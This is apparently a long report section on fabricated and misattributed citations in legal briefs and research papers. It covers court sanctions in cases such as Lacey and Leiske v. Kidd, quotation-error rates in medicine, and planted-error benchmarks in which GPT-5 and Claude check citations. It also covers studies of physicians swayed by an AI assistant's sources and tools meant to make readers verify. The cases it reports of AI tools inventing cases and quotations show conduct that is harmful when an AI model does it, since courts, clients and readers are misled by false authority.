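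Two decisions seemed especially helpful to her. The brief quoted *Booth v. Allstate Insurance Co.* as holding that an insurer cannot use privilege to hide evidence of bad faith. Wilner searched Westlaw for *Booth* by citation and then by party names, and found nothing. The other decision, *National Steel Products*, was real but did not contain the long passage the brief quoted.

Wilner wrote that he had been "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the fake authorities and had looked them up to learn more. He added that he had come close to including them in an order. Other readers who find a citation convincing may have less reason to check it.

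When he asked about the two citations, the lawyers sent a corrected brief within hours. It fixed those two but left about half a dozen other errors. They thanked him for catching the mistakes and did not mention AI until he ordered them to explain under oath.

Trent Copeland, a partner at the firm Ellis George, prepared an outline with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI tool and Google's chatbot Gemini. He sent it to lawyers at another firm, K&L Gates, without telling them he had used AI. The associate who wrote the brief checked the cases he had found himself on Westlaw, but not those in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George, knew its standards and assumed that somebody there had checked them. He didn't know that AI was involved, so he was relying on the law firm's reputation.

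Wilner estimated that about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way. The lawyers' own declarations list ten.

| Fault | Citations |
|---|---|
| No such case | *Booth*, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana* |
| Real case, false or inaccurate quotation | *National Steel*, *Aetna*, *Lipton*, *Zurich American* |
| Real case, words wrongly placed in quotation marks | *People v. Superior Court*, *Costco* |
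| Real case, wrong page | *Wellpoint*, *Nei* |

An existence check would have caught only two of the ten.

Neither the order nor the declarations connect any of these errors to a particular tool. Copeland thought he had started with CoCounsel and used Gemini only briefly, but he could not say whether a tool had produced the errors or he had copied something down wrongly. Human error is possible, since even the sworn lists of corrections cite a New York decision at "137 A.2d 401". The A.2d series does not cover New York's courts, and the intended series was presumably A.D.2d, which does. The two invented cases could have come from Gemini, so *Lacey* does not prove that a Westlaw product made up a case.

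Ellis George nevertheless cited the brands in its defence, arguing that Copeland deserved leniency because he had used AI tools "specifically designed for legal professionals". It did not mention Gemini in that argument. Wilner was not persuaded and called the undisclosed use of AI "flat-out wrong". He threw out the briefs, refused Lacey the documents she wanted and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, mostly to cover his own fees for dealing with the problem. He did not punish any lawyer individually.

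### Other court decisions that name a legal product

Two later decisions also involve Westlaw's tools. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati found errors in a brief a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel. Berman (2026), in *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*, notes that the lawyer appears to have used CoCounsel after August 2025, so these errors probably came from the newer version. Demir describes *Mercante v. Tarzia* (October 2026), in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

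With *Lacey*, that makes three decisions that name a legal research product, and there are probably others. There seems to be no published count of such decisions. The totals in Charlotin's database and the warning labels on Westlaw and Lexis cover fabrications from any AI tool. Warren found 22 cases with non-existent citations in about a month of 2025, and also did not sort them by product.

Even a complete count of incidents would not give an error rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many briefs lawyers have written with these tools. Afane and colleagues note that most reported incidents involve consumer chatbots. This may be because legal products search a real database and so invent fewer cases. But people without a lawyer account for more than half of the American entries in Charlotin's list, and few of them are likely to pay for Westlaw or Lexis. Consumer chatbots would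 therefore account for most entries even if both kinds of tool were equally unreliable.

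## Real sources that do not support the claim

Most of the faulty citations in *Lacey* named real cases, so finding those cases on Westlaw would not have exposed the problem. Misattributed citations like these look credible because nearly all of their details are correct.

### Five ways to misuse a real source

The mildest fault is a wrong page number. A brief in *Gametek v. Zynga*, written before lawyers had chatbots, cited page 67 of the Supreme Court's decision in *Benson* instead of page 68. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, list this among the human errors their checking software found. A reader who looks up *Benson* will still find the case despite the wrong page number.

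A false quotation is more serious. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gives the example of a court filing that quoted *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* on a lawyer's duty to supervise. The case exists and the citation is accurate, but the quoted words are not in the decision. They resemble principles that the *Zubulake* decisions discuss, so someone who knows the case might find them familiar.

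A writer can also misstate what a court decided. The defence in *Jakes v. Youngblood* cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that people who sue over embarrassing statements must show exactly what was defamatory and where it came from. According to Liu and colleagues, *Blackwell* does not address identifying the defamatory words. Someone who looked up the citation would still find *Blackwell* at the cited volume and page.

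Other sources are only loosely related to the claim. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, describe a claim that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. The cited sources were real but did not mention the syndrome.

The last kind overstates what a source found. For their test, Liu and colleagues took a sentence saying that "these rules" could not support a claim for retaliatory discharge (firing someone in revenge) and changed it to say that no private policy could support such a claim under Kansas law. The cited case says something close to this, so even a reader who opens it and skims may accept the altered claim.

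All five pass an existence check because it only compares the citation with a catalogue. Catalogues list where a decision or article begins, but rarely what is on each page. All five also pass a match check, because the names, date and address belong to the same source.

### A correction that removed the quotation marks

In January 2026 the plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, filed a brief with false quotations. Their opponents pointed this out five days later. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, acknowledged the use of an AI tool to revise the text and filed a corrected brief, in which he had removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements.

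Vice Chancellor Lori Will gave an example in her July order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026). The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries, people who manage something on others' behalf, almost always share the financial interests of the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is about using company funds for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

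When the other side objected again, Rollo replied that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". Checking whether the authorities exist could test only the first of those statements.

His correction also made the errors harder to find. A reader can search the text of a decision for a quoted phrase and see within seconds that it is missing. Without quotation marks, the same sentence becomes a paraphrase, and the reader has to read through the decision to be sure nothing in it has that meaning.

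Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, which he used for the brief. He assigned the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without confirming the authorities himself. In November, Will ordered him to pay $2,500. She did not penalize the firm, which had a written AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

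Brinsa also describes a Justice Department lawyer who filed false quotations and misstated holdings, then told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake. The department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

### Errors of quotation before chatbots

Medical researchers have counted misattributed citations since the 1980s. They call these quotation errors, even when the author used no quotation marks. A major error is a claim that the source does not support at all. A minor error is a smaller inaccuracy, such as writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

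Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong, including 11.9% with major errors. Their 2025 update covered 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations, and lowered the estimates to 16.9% for all errors (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and 8.0% for major errors.

The rates in the two reviews differ because of how they were calculated, not because authors became more careful. Many of the original studies counted errors in quotations but divided by the number of references, which is smaller because papers often cite the same reference more than once. In the studies that reported both numbers, authors cited each reference 1.56 times on average. If a set of papers has 100 references, cites them 156 times and makes 25 errors, the error rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. When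 Baethge and Jergas recalculated their 2015 estimate per quotation, it fell to 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* makes a similar correction and arrives at 14.5%.

The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, and the error rate stayed flat throughout. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so chatbots could have caused almost none of the errors.

Results vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study could plausibly find a rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. The total also includes citations of a review article instead of the original research, and the review may still contain the claim. The 8.0% for major errors is therefore the better guide to how often a cited source fails to support a claim.

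Even that lower figure is about thirty times the 0.27% of references in PubMed Central that Zhao and colleagues estimate to be fabricated. The comparison is rough, because one figure is a share of quotations and the other a share of references, but it suggests that a reader of medical papers is far more likely to encounter real sources that authors have misread than sources that don't exist. It does not show whether authors who use AI misrepresent their sources more or less often than authors did before.

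### Planted errors in 1,300 excerpts

Software can look up thousands of citations quickly, but to catch misattributed ones it must also read the sources. LePhantomCite, a planted-error test by Liu and colleagues, measures both abilities on 1,300 excerpts. The team took 1,000 excerpts from appeals briefs written before chatbots and planted errors in half of them. For the other 300, they used summaries of court holdings written by language models and checked them against Westlaw. Together the excerpts contain 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them faulty.

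The researchers kept 390 excerpts for the final test. GPT-5 could search CourtListener and the web, open decisions and look for phrases in them. It had 30 steps for each excerpt. Claude Opus 4.8 worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with similar access. The first column of results gives the figures Liu and colleagues originally announced, and the other two columns come from their later paper.

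| Planted error | GPT-5, first announced | GPT-5, later paper | Claude Opus 4.8, later paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and address of different cases | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misstated content | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| False quotation | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Wrong page | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |

In the later figures, GPT-5 caught false quotations more often than misstated content, even though the planted misquotations changed only a word or two and kept the meaning. Rollo's correction turned a false quotation into misstated content.

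The high catch rates came with many false alarms. Fewer than half of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. Claude missed more errors, but 76% of its flags were correct. Some of the false alarms came from gaps in the free databases. The test included 132 sound citations that CourtListener could not find, and GPT-5 flagged a quarter of them.

Page numbers can also be hard to check for lack of access, because the official page breaks come from commercial publishers and free copies usually omit them. In one excerpt, GPT-5 had to check two phrases that a brief placed on pages 608 and 609 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. It found both phrases in CourtListener's copy of the decision, which had no page markers. At step 28 it found a court committee's document that gave page 608 for one of them. GPT-5 left the page reference unresolved and did not flag it. That was sensible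 because the reference was correct, but a wrong page number in the same decision would have looked the same.

Better access would not solve the whole problem. Verma gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. The models detected at least 93% of the errors when Verma had swapped in an unrelated case. When Verma had changed only the page cited, GPT-5 detected 55.5% of the errors in court opinions and 77.0% of those in briefs. The models that missed such errors tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. GPT-5 also rejected 14.4% of the sound citations in briefs, or about six in a brief with 40 sound citations.

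Some of the apparent misses may have been correct, because a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Three legal analysts labelled a small sample and agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. When told to check the specific page cited, the models caught more errors but also rejected more sound citations.

### How often AI answers have this fault

The best models now rarely invent sources, at least on some subjects. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of questions on Thai law, measured how often models cite a law or section that does not exist when they answer from memory. The rate was 0.2% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra. However, this measure would count a citation to a real section as correct even if the section does not support the claim.

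The figures are much worse in tests of whether the cited source supports the claim, though the systems tested were weaker. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) examined a research assistant built on a model small enough to run on a personal device. Even in the assistant's best configuration, the cited paper did not support about 42% of the claims that had citations. Another model graded the claims, and the assistant could search only research papers.

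In dermatology, Chanda and colleagues had physicians judge whether the passages an AI assistant cited supported its answers. On 192 questions that three physicians each assessed, they judged 60.6% of the cited passages to support the answer, which is the more relevant figure for a reader who opens just one of several. For a reader who needs only one good source, it matters more that 80.2% of the questions had at least one passage judged to support the answer.

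These conditions were favourable in one way, because Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which the assistant's search system had classified its own results as sufficient. But the answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model much less capable than today's best. Neither study gives a rate for the chatbots most people use.

### Forty-six physicians and their sources

Chanda and colleagues wanted to know what physicians do with such citations. Their assistant, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, and searches again up to twice if it rates the results as insufficient. It then answers a multiple-choice question and lists the passages it used.

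Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians from 21 countries answer 16 questions each, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first chose an answer alone. Then they saw CORA's answer with its sources and marked whether each source supported that answer. They were told to judge this separately from whether they thought CORA was right. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so a trusted title could not have swayed anyone.

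Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA or saw CORA's answers without citations, so part of the gain could have come from a second look at the question.

The most informative decisions are the 219 in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

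| Physician's view of the sources | CORA right: physician switched to its answer | CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw support for a wrong answer gave up their own correct one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support.

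With groups this small, a single decision changes the percentage by about four points. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% for the 34.8% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92.0% figure. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The larger difficulty is that nobody assigned the support at random. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have rated the sources as more supportive. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one will also tend to come with passages that seem to fit it, and it might have persuaded physicians without them. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that the result is observational and propose an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with supporting sources, merely relevant sources, contradictory sources or none.

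Trusting apparent support was still a reasonable policy on these questions. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 decisions in the top row of the table (84%), compared with 50 of 75 in the bottom row (67%). Perceived support was therefore some indication that CORA was right, and physicians who followed it gained 93 right answers and lost 15. They were arguably too suspicious when they saw no support, since they rejected 33 correct answers to avoid 23 wrong ones. Someone who copied CORA every time would have scored about 87.5%, higher than the physicians' final average.

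The average does not show what kind of error remains. A physician who rejects good advice is no worse off than without the assistant, but one who drops a correct diagnosis because a passage on the right disease seemed to confirm the wrong answer has done harm that would not otherwise have happened, and can cite a source for it. Specialists made this error with the passage in front of them and the relevant sentences highlighted, just after answering whether it supported the claim. Visitors to Search Arena, who gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones, had much less help.

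### When a tick says "verified"

A commercial citation checker can put a tick beside every citation that passes. Readers may then treat the tick as they once treated correct format, as a sign that somebody has checked the source. They may be wrong, depending on which check the software ran, and they can't learn that from the word "verified".

The report in Verma's *Zubulake* example gives the citation a tick, because the case exists and the citation is accurate, and the quotation a cross, because it is not in the decision. A product that ran only the first check would show only the tick, which would be accurate. The positive Shepard's symbol that Lexis+ AI displayed beside *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* was also accurate, although the answer above it relied on abandoned law.

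A rough calculation shows how much the kind of check matters. Suppose readers see 1,000 citations to real sources, and 80 of the sources do not support the claim, as the rate of major errors in medical journals suggests. If the citations carry no marks, readers open some of the sources and catch 20 of the 80.

An existence check puts a tick on all 1,000 citations. The tick doesn't show whether a source supports the claim, so a ticked citation still has an 8% chance of being unsupported. If readers stop opening sources because of the ticks, they will miss all 80 unsupported citations instead of 60, and the check will have made them worse off.

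Now suppose the software reads the sources and does as well as GPT-5 did on wrong pages in Verma's briefs. It withholds the tick from about 62 of the 80 bad citations and about 132 good ones. Of the 806 citations with a tick, about 18, or 2.3%, are unsupported. Readers who open nothing with a tick will miss those 18, far fewer than the 60 they would have missed on their own. They would still have to look into nearly 200 citations without a tick, most of them sound, and might come to ignore the missing ticks too.

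We can only guess how much a tick would reduce checking. The closest evidence comes from other settings, such as Skitka's flight simulator, where students missed events that their monitoring aid failed to flag. A tick could equally save readers time on the easy checks and leave them more time for reading. Researchers could test this by planting a few misattributed citations in a brief, giving lawyers versions with and without ticks, and recording which cases they open.

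## Interventions meant to make readers check

Looking up a wholly invented citation will almost always expose it, so whether it is caught depends largely on whether anyone looks. Psychologists and software designers have tried to get people to be more careful by making text harder to read, delaying a computer's advice or marking doubtful passages. Courts and conferences can also check reference lists with software or require authors to produce their sources.

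### Type that is hard to read

If easy-to-read text makes readers less critical, hard-to-read text might make them more so. Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and two colleagues tested this in *Overcoming Intuition* (2007) with 40 Princeton students and three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but actually costs 5. Among students who read the puzzles in clear black type, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in small grey italics.

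The study had only about 20 people in each group, so it could detect a modest effect only if its results happened to exaggerate that effect. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), by Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues, combined its data with those from 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,000 people. The hard-to-read type slowed people down slightly but made no difference to how many puzzles they solved, and the researchers found no subgroup that benefited.

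That small delay is the only part of the idea left, and it helps little with citations. The bat-and-ball puzzle contains everything a reader needs to solve it, so extra thought could in principle help, but a judge who reads the citation to *Varghese* slowly will find nothing in it to show that the case doesn't exist.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this approach, called cognitive forcing, to AI advice. The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to swap the ingredient highest in carbohydrates for one with fewer and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested swaps and gave reasons, but for a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates.

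In the ordinary versions, the advice appeared at once, sometimes with a note of the AI's confidence. In the three forcing versions, people had to click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then decide whether to change it. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

| Result when the AI was wrong | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
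| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole swap right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI on the whole swap | – | 30% | 26% |

Forcing reduced overreliance in the choice of ingredient, but the difference in the last row is not statistically significant. The three procedures worked about equally well. People who never saw the AI's advice still did best on these meals, so forcing undid only part of the harm caused by seeing it.

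Forcing also did not improve overall accuracy. Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72% to about 67%. A similar tradeoff would be worthwhile for citations, because readers who needlessly doubt a real citation can look it up.

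Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but the slightly lower ratings for trust and preference could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted a design more also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong, which may only mean that trusting people follow advice.

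The benefit also seemed to depend on personality. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, forcing raised the share of whole swaps they got right when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, it rose from 3% to 6%, which is not a significant change. But both groups gained about equally on the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, which makes the difference between them less certain.

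### Later tests of forcing

Results since then have been mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed five pieces of writing by GPT-4o, each with the plan GPT-4o had followed to write it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, a second considered what would happen if a crucial step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

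People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who considered changes accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the people who had no prompt, so the main results don't establish that the assumptions prompt is better than no prompt.

A further analysis, adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to show the opposite, with the assumptions prompt roughly halving the odds of an accurate answer. But it also shows people doing better on the faulty plans than on the sound ones, while the unadjusted figures show them doing worse. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model was predicting wrong answers, in which case the prompt helped.

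*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbot designs, cites a 373-person experiment in which forcing procedures failed more clearly. AI recommendations biased participants' judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of the three procedures tested reduced that bias. They failed especially with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

An intervention can also make readers think without making them look anything up. Participants in the meal experiment could see the AI's mistake in the photograph, but a lawyer can wait 30 seconds, or write down the holding they hope to find, and still accept an invented case without looking it up.

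### Making a check cheap

Designers can make advice easier to check instead of harder to accept. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. Earlier studies found that explanations did not stop people from following wrong advice. In those studies, checking an explanation took about as much effort as doing the task unaided, so people had little reason to check.

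Researchers asked 731 people to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. In hard mazes, where checking an explanation took much less work than solving the maze, people with explanations followed wrong advice less often. Simpler explanations helped more, and so did a larger payment for correct answers.

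A working link makes a citation much faster to check. If each link opens the right page and a reader needs ten seconds to compare the title and authors, checking 39 references takes six and a half minutes instead of more than three hours. At İlter's rate of 0.14% fabricated references, a ten-second check saves time if a missed fake would waste more than about two hours. For a two-minute check, that threshold is 24 hours.

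Even so, many people skip easy checks. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, although each had links on four of the eight questions. Participants opened links for about 26% of the answers that had them. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and they opened links for 64% of such answers. Thinking aloud may have made them more careful, though they also had a different task.

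When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not open them. That gap is too small for clicking to explain the whole benefit of links in that experiment.

Vasconcelos and colleagues' account suggests why people skip even quick checks. Most lookups turn up nothing wrong, and a reviewer who misses a fake seldom faces consequences, so lawyers may not look up a precedent even though that takes minutes and finding one can take hours. Links also do little to reduce the effort of checking whether a source supports a claim, because the reader still has to read the source.

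### Warnings inside an answer

Some AI systems colour the parts of an answer that may be unreliable. Li and Aral gave 817 of their participants highlighted search answers without links. In these answers, orange marked statements that conflicted with other pages and green marked statements with valid sources. Some answers had both colours and others only orange. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on the seven-point scale, and people spent about five seconds less on each page.

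The study concludes that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low. The experiment can't show this, because no answer had only green marks. Trust was 0.338 points lower in answers with only orange marks than in answers with both colours. If about half the highlighted answers were orange-only and half had both colours, trust in the two-colour answers was almost the same as in answers with no highlighting, and the orange-only answers account for the fall.

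The experiment also can't show whether highlighting helps people separate true statements from false ones, because participants rated each answer as a whole. Two of the nine answers, on inflation and vaccines, contained known errors. Highlighting lowered trust in those two, but also in the answers on healthcare, taxes and climate change. Participants had no links to open, so they couldn't easily follow up a warning.

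Contradictions in an answer can serve as a warning without any special design. Three of the 12 wrong explanations that Kim and colleagues used happened to contradict themselves. One claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

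The study did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have been easier for other reasons. Participants still accepted more than two-thirds of the self-contradictory answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, which might have helped with the *Varghese* excerpt, where the plaintiff changes. A bare citation, though, usually has too little text to contain a contradiction.

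A chatbot user can sometimes expose a contradiction by asking several times who wrote a paper. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, mention research that treats inconsistent author lists as a sign that a reference is fake. A judge or reviewer who sees only the finished document can't use this method.

### Requiring the source itself

The table lists the checks that each measure requires and what can still get through. None of the measures relies on a format check, which fabricated citations usually pass.

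| Measure | Check it forces | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-read type | None | Every kind of false citation |
| Waiting, or answering first | None | Any fake that does not conflict with what the reader knows |
| A link beside the citation | None, though existence and match checks become cheaper | Anything, if nobody opens the link |
| Highlighted doubts or contradictions | None | Fakes without a mark, and those whose marks readers ignore |
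| An attached copy of the source | Existence, and match if someone compares the details | A copy that a chatbot wrote, or a real source that does not support the claim |
| A written supporting passage | Support, if the author takes it from the source | An invented passage that nobody looks up, or a real one out of context |
| Automatic title search | Existence | Real titles with false authors, and real sources that do not support the claim |
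| Automatic comparison of all fields | Existence and match | Real sources that do not support the claim, and false entries in the database |

A rule that lawyers must attach every case they cite would make even those who suspect nothing look for each case. The associate in *Lacey* trusted the outline because of the firm that sent it. To attach *Booth v. Allstate*, he would have had to look for a case that does not exist. The rule would also save the judge and the other side from each having to look for the case.

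An attached copy of a case has to come from a court or publisher. When Judge Castel ordered the lawyers in *Mata* to produce the cases they had cited, they filed text that ChatGPT had written. A link to an official record is harder to fake, but some genuine decisions are missing from free databases, and a strict rule could penalise people who can't afford Westlaw. Attaching cases would have done little about most of the faulty citations in *Lacey*, because they were to real decisions.

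A court or journal could ask the author to copy out the passage that supports each important claim. This is a kind of cognitive forcing, but an honest author can't complete it without opening the source. A careless author could paste a passage from a chatbot, but a reader with access to the source can search for the exact words in seconds. It is harder to catch a genuine passage that only seems to support the claim, like those that misled some of the physicians using CORA.

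### Automatic checks at submission

Journals and conferences can run every reference list through software before a reviewer sees it. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on references they had checked by hand. The last column gives the diagnosticity of each tool's flags, which is the share of faulty references it flagged divided by the share of good ones it flagged. A value of 1 means the tool flagged both at the same rate, so a flag is no evidence that a reference is faulty.

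| Tool | Faulty references flagged, out of 33 | Good references flagged, out of 71 | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) | 2.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) | 1.9 |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) | 2.2 |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) | 1.0 |
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) | 1.9 |

HalRef flagged good references about as often as faulty ones, perhaps partly because it is designed for papers in one conference's template. One of the three test documents supplied 26 of the 33 faulty references, so different documents could produce a different ranking.

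Even the best ratio in the table is too low for routine screening. If 0.14% of references (about 1 in 700) are fabricated, a reference flagged by Hallucinator has only about a 1 in 320 chance of being fake. In a paper with 39 genuine references, Hallucinator would wrongly flag about 15.

Many of the tools' errors come from misreading references or searching too few databases. HalluCiteChecker searches local copies of three collections, mostly in computing and related sciences, so it can't confirm that a typical history book or medical article exists. The other four tools search wider indexes, but those also have gaps, and some limit how many searches a tool can make.

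Software can raise far fewer false alarms if it checks less. Xu and colleagues' program compares only titles, and it searches the web before flagging a reference. It flagged about 0.1% of 2.2 million references, and 29% of those flags were correct. However, it accepts any title at least 90% similar to a real one, and because it doesn't check authors, it misses chimeric references with real titles.

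Neralla and colleagues tested a tool that does compare authors, on a platform one of them had developed. They ran it on the 100 fabricated citations that GPTZero had found in NeurIPS papers. The tool looks for the closest real papers in Semantic Scholar, a large free index, and scores each match from 0 to 100:

score = 0.60 × title match + 0.25 × author match + 0.15 × journal match

It labels references scoring 80 or above "verified", those from 60 to just under 80 "partial", and those below 60 "likely hallucinated". Of the 100 fakes, it labeled 66 likely hallucinated, 28 partial and 6 verified. The detection rate is 94% if an editor follows up the partial matches and 66% if not.

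This choice is especially important for chimeric references because of how the formula scores them. A reference with a real title and entirely false authors scores between 60 and 75, so the tool always labels it partial if it can read the author list. If it can't, it uses the title's score in place of the authors' score, and a fake with a real title can score 100. Two of the six fakes that the tool verified passed for this reason.

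The title match averaged 62 across the fakes, and the author match only 8. Giving authors more weight would probably catch more fakes, but might also flag more genuine references with a missing or misspelt name. Neralla and colleagues tested no genuine references, so their results don't show how often the tool raises false alarms, and a program that flagged every reference would have scored 100%.

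Checks at submission can still find fabricated citations that reviewers miss. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks for the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 already accepted papers. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 70.2% of researchers strongly supported automatic checks.

Editors could send the flags to the authors before involving a reviewer. An author who has read a genuine source can usually answer a false alarm in a minute by supplying a link, and one who can't find the source learns that it may not exist. Penalties would give authors another reason to check. Badalova and Mayr cite a *Nature* report that researchers who use hallucinated references will face a ban from arXiv, but a flag from any of these tools would be far too weak to justify a ban.
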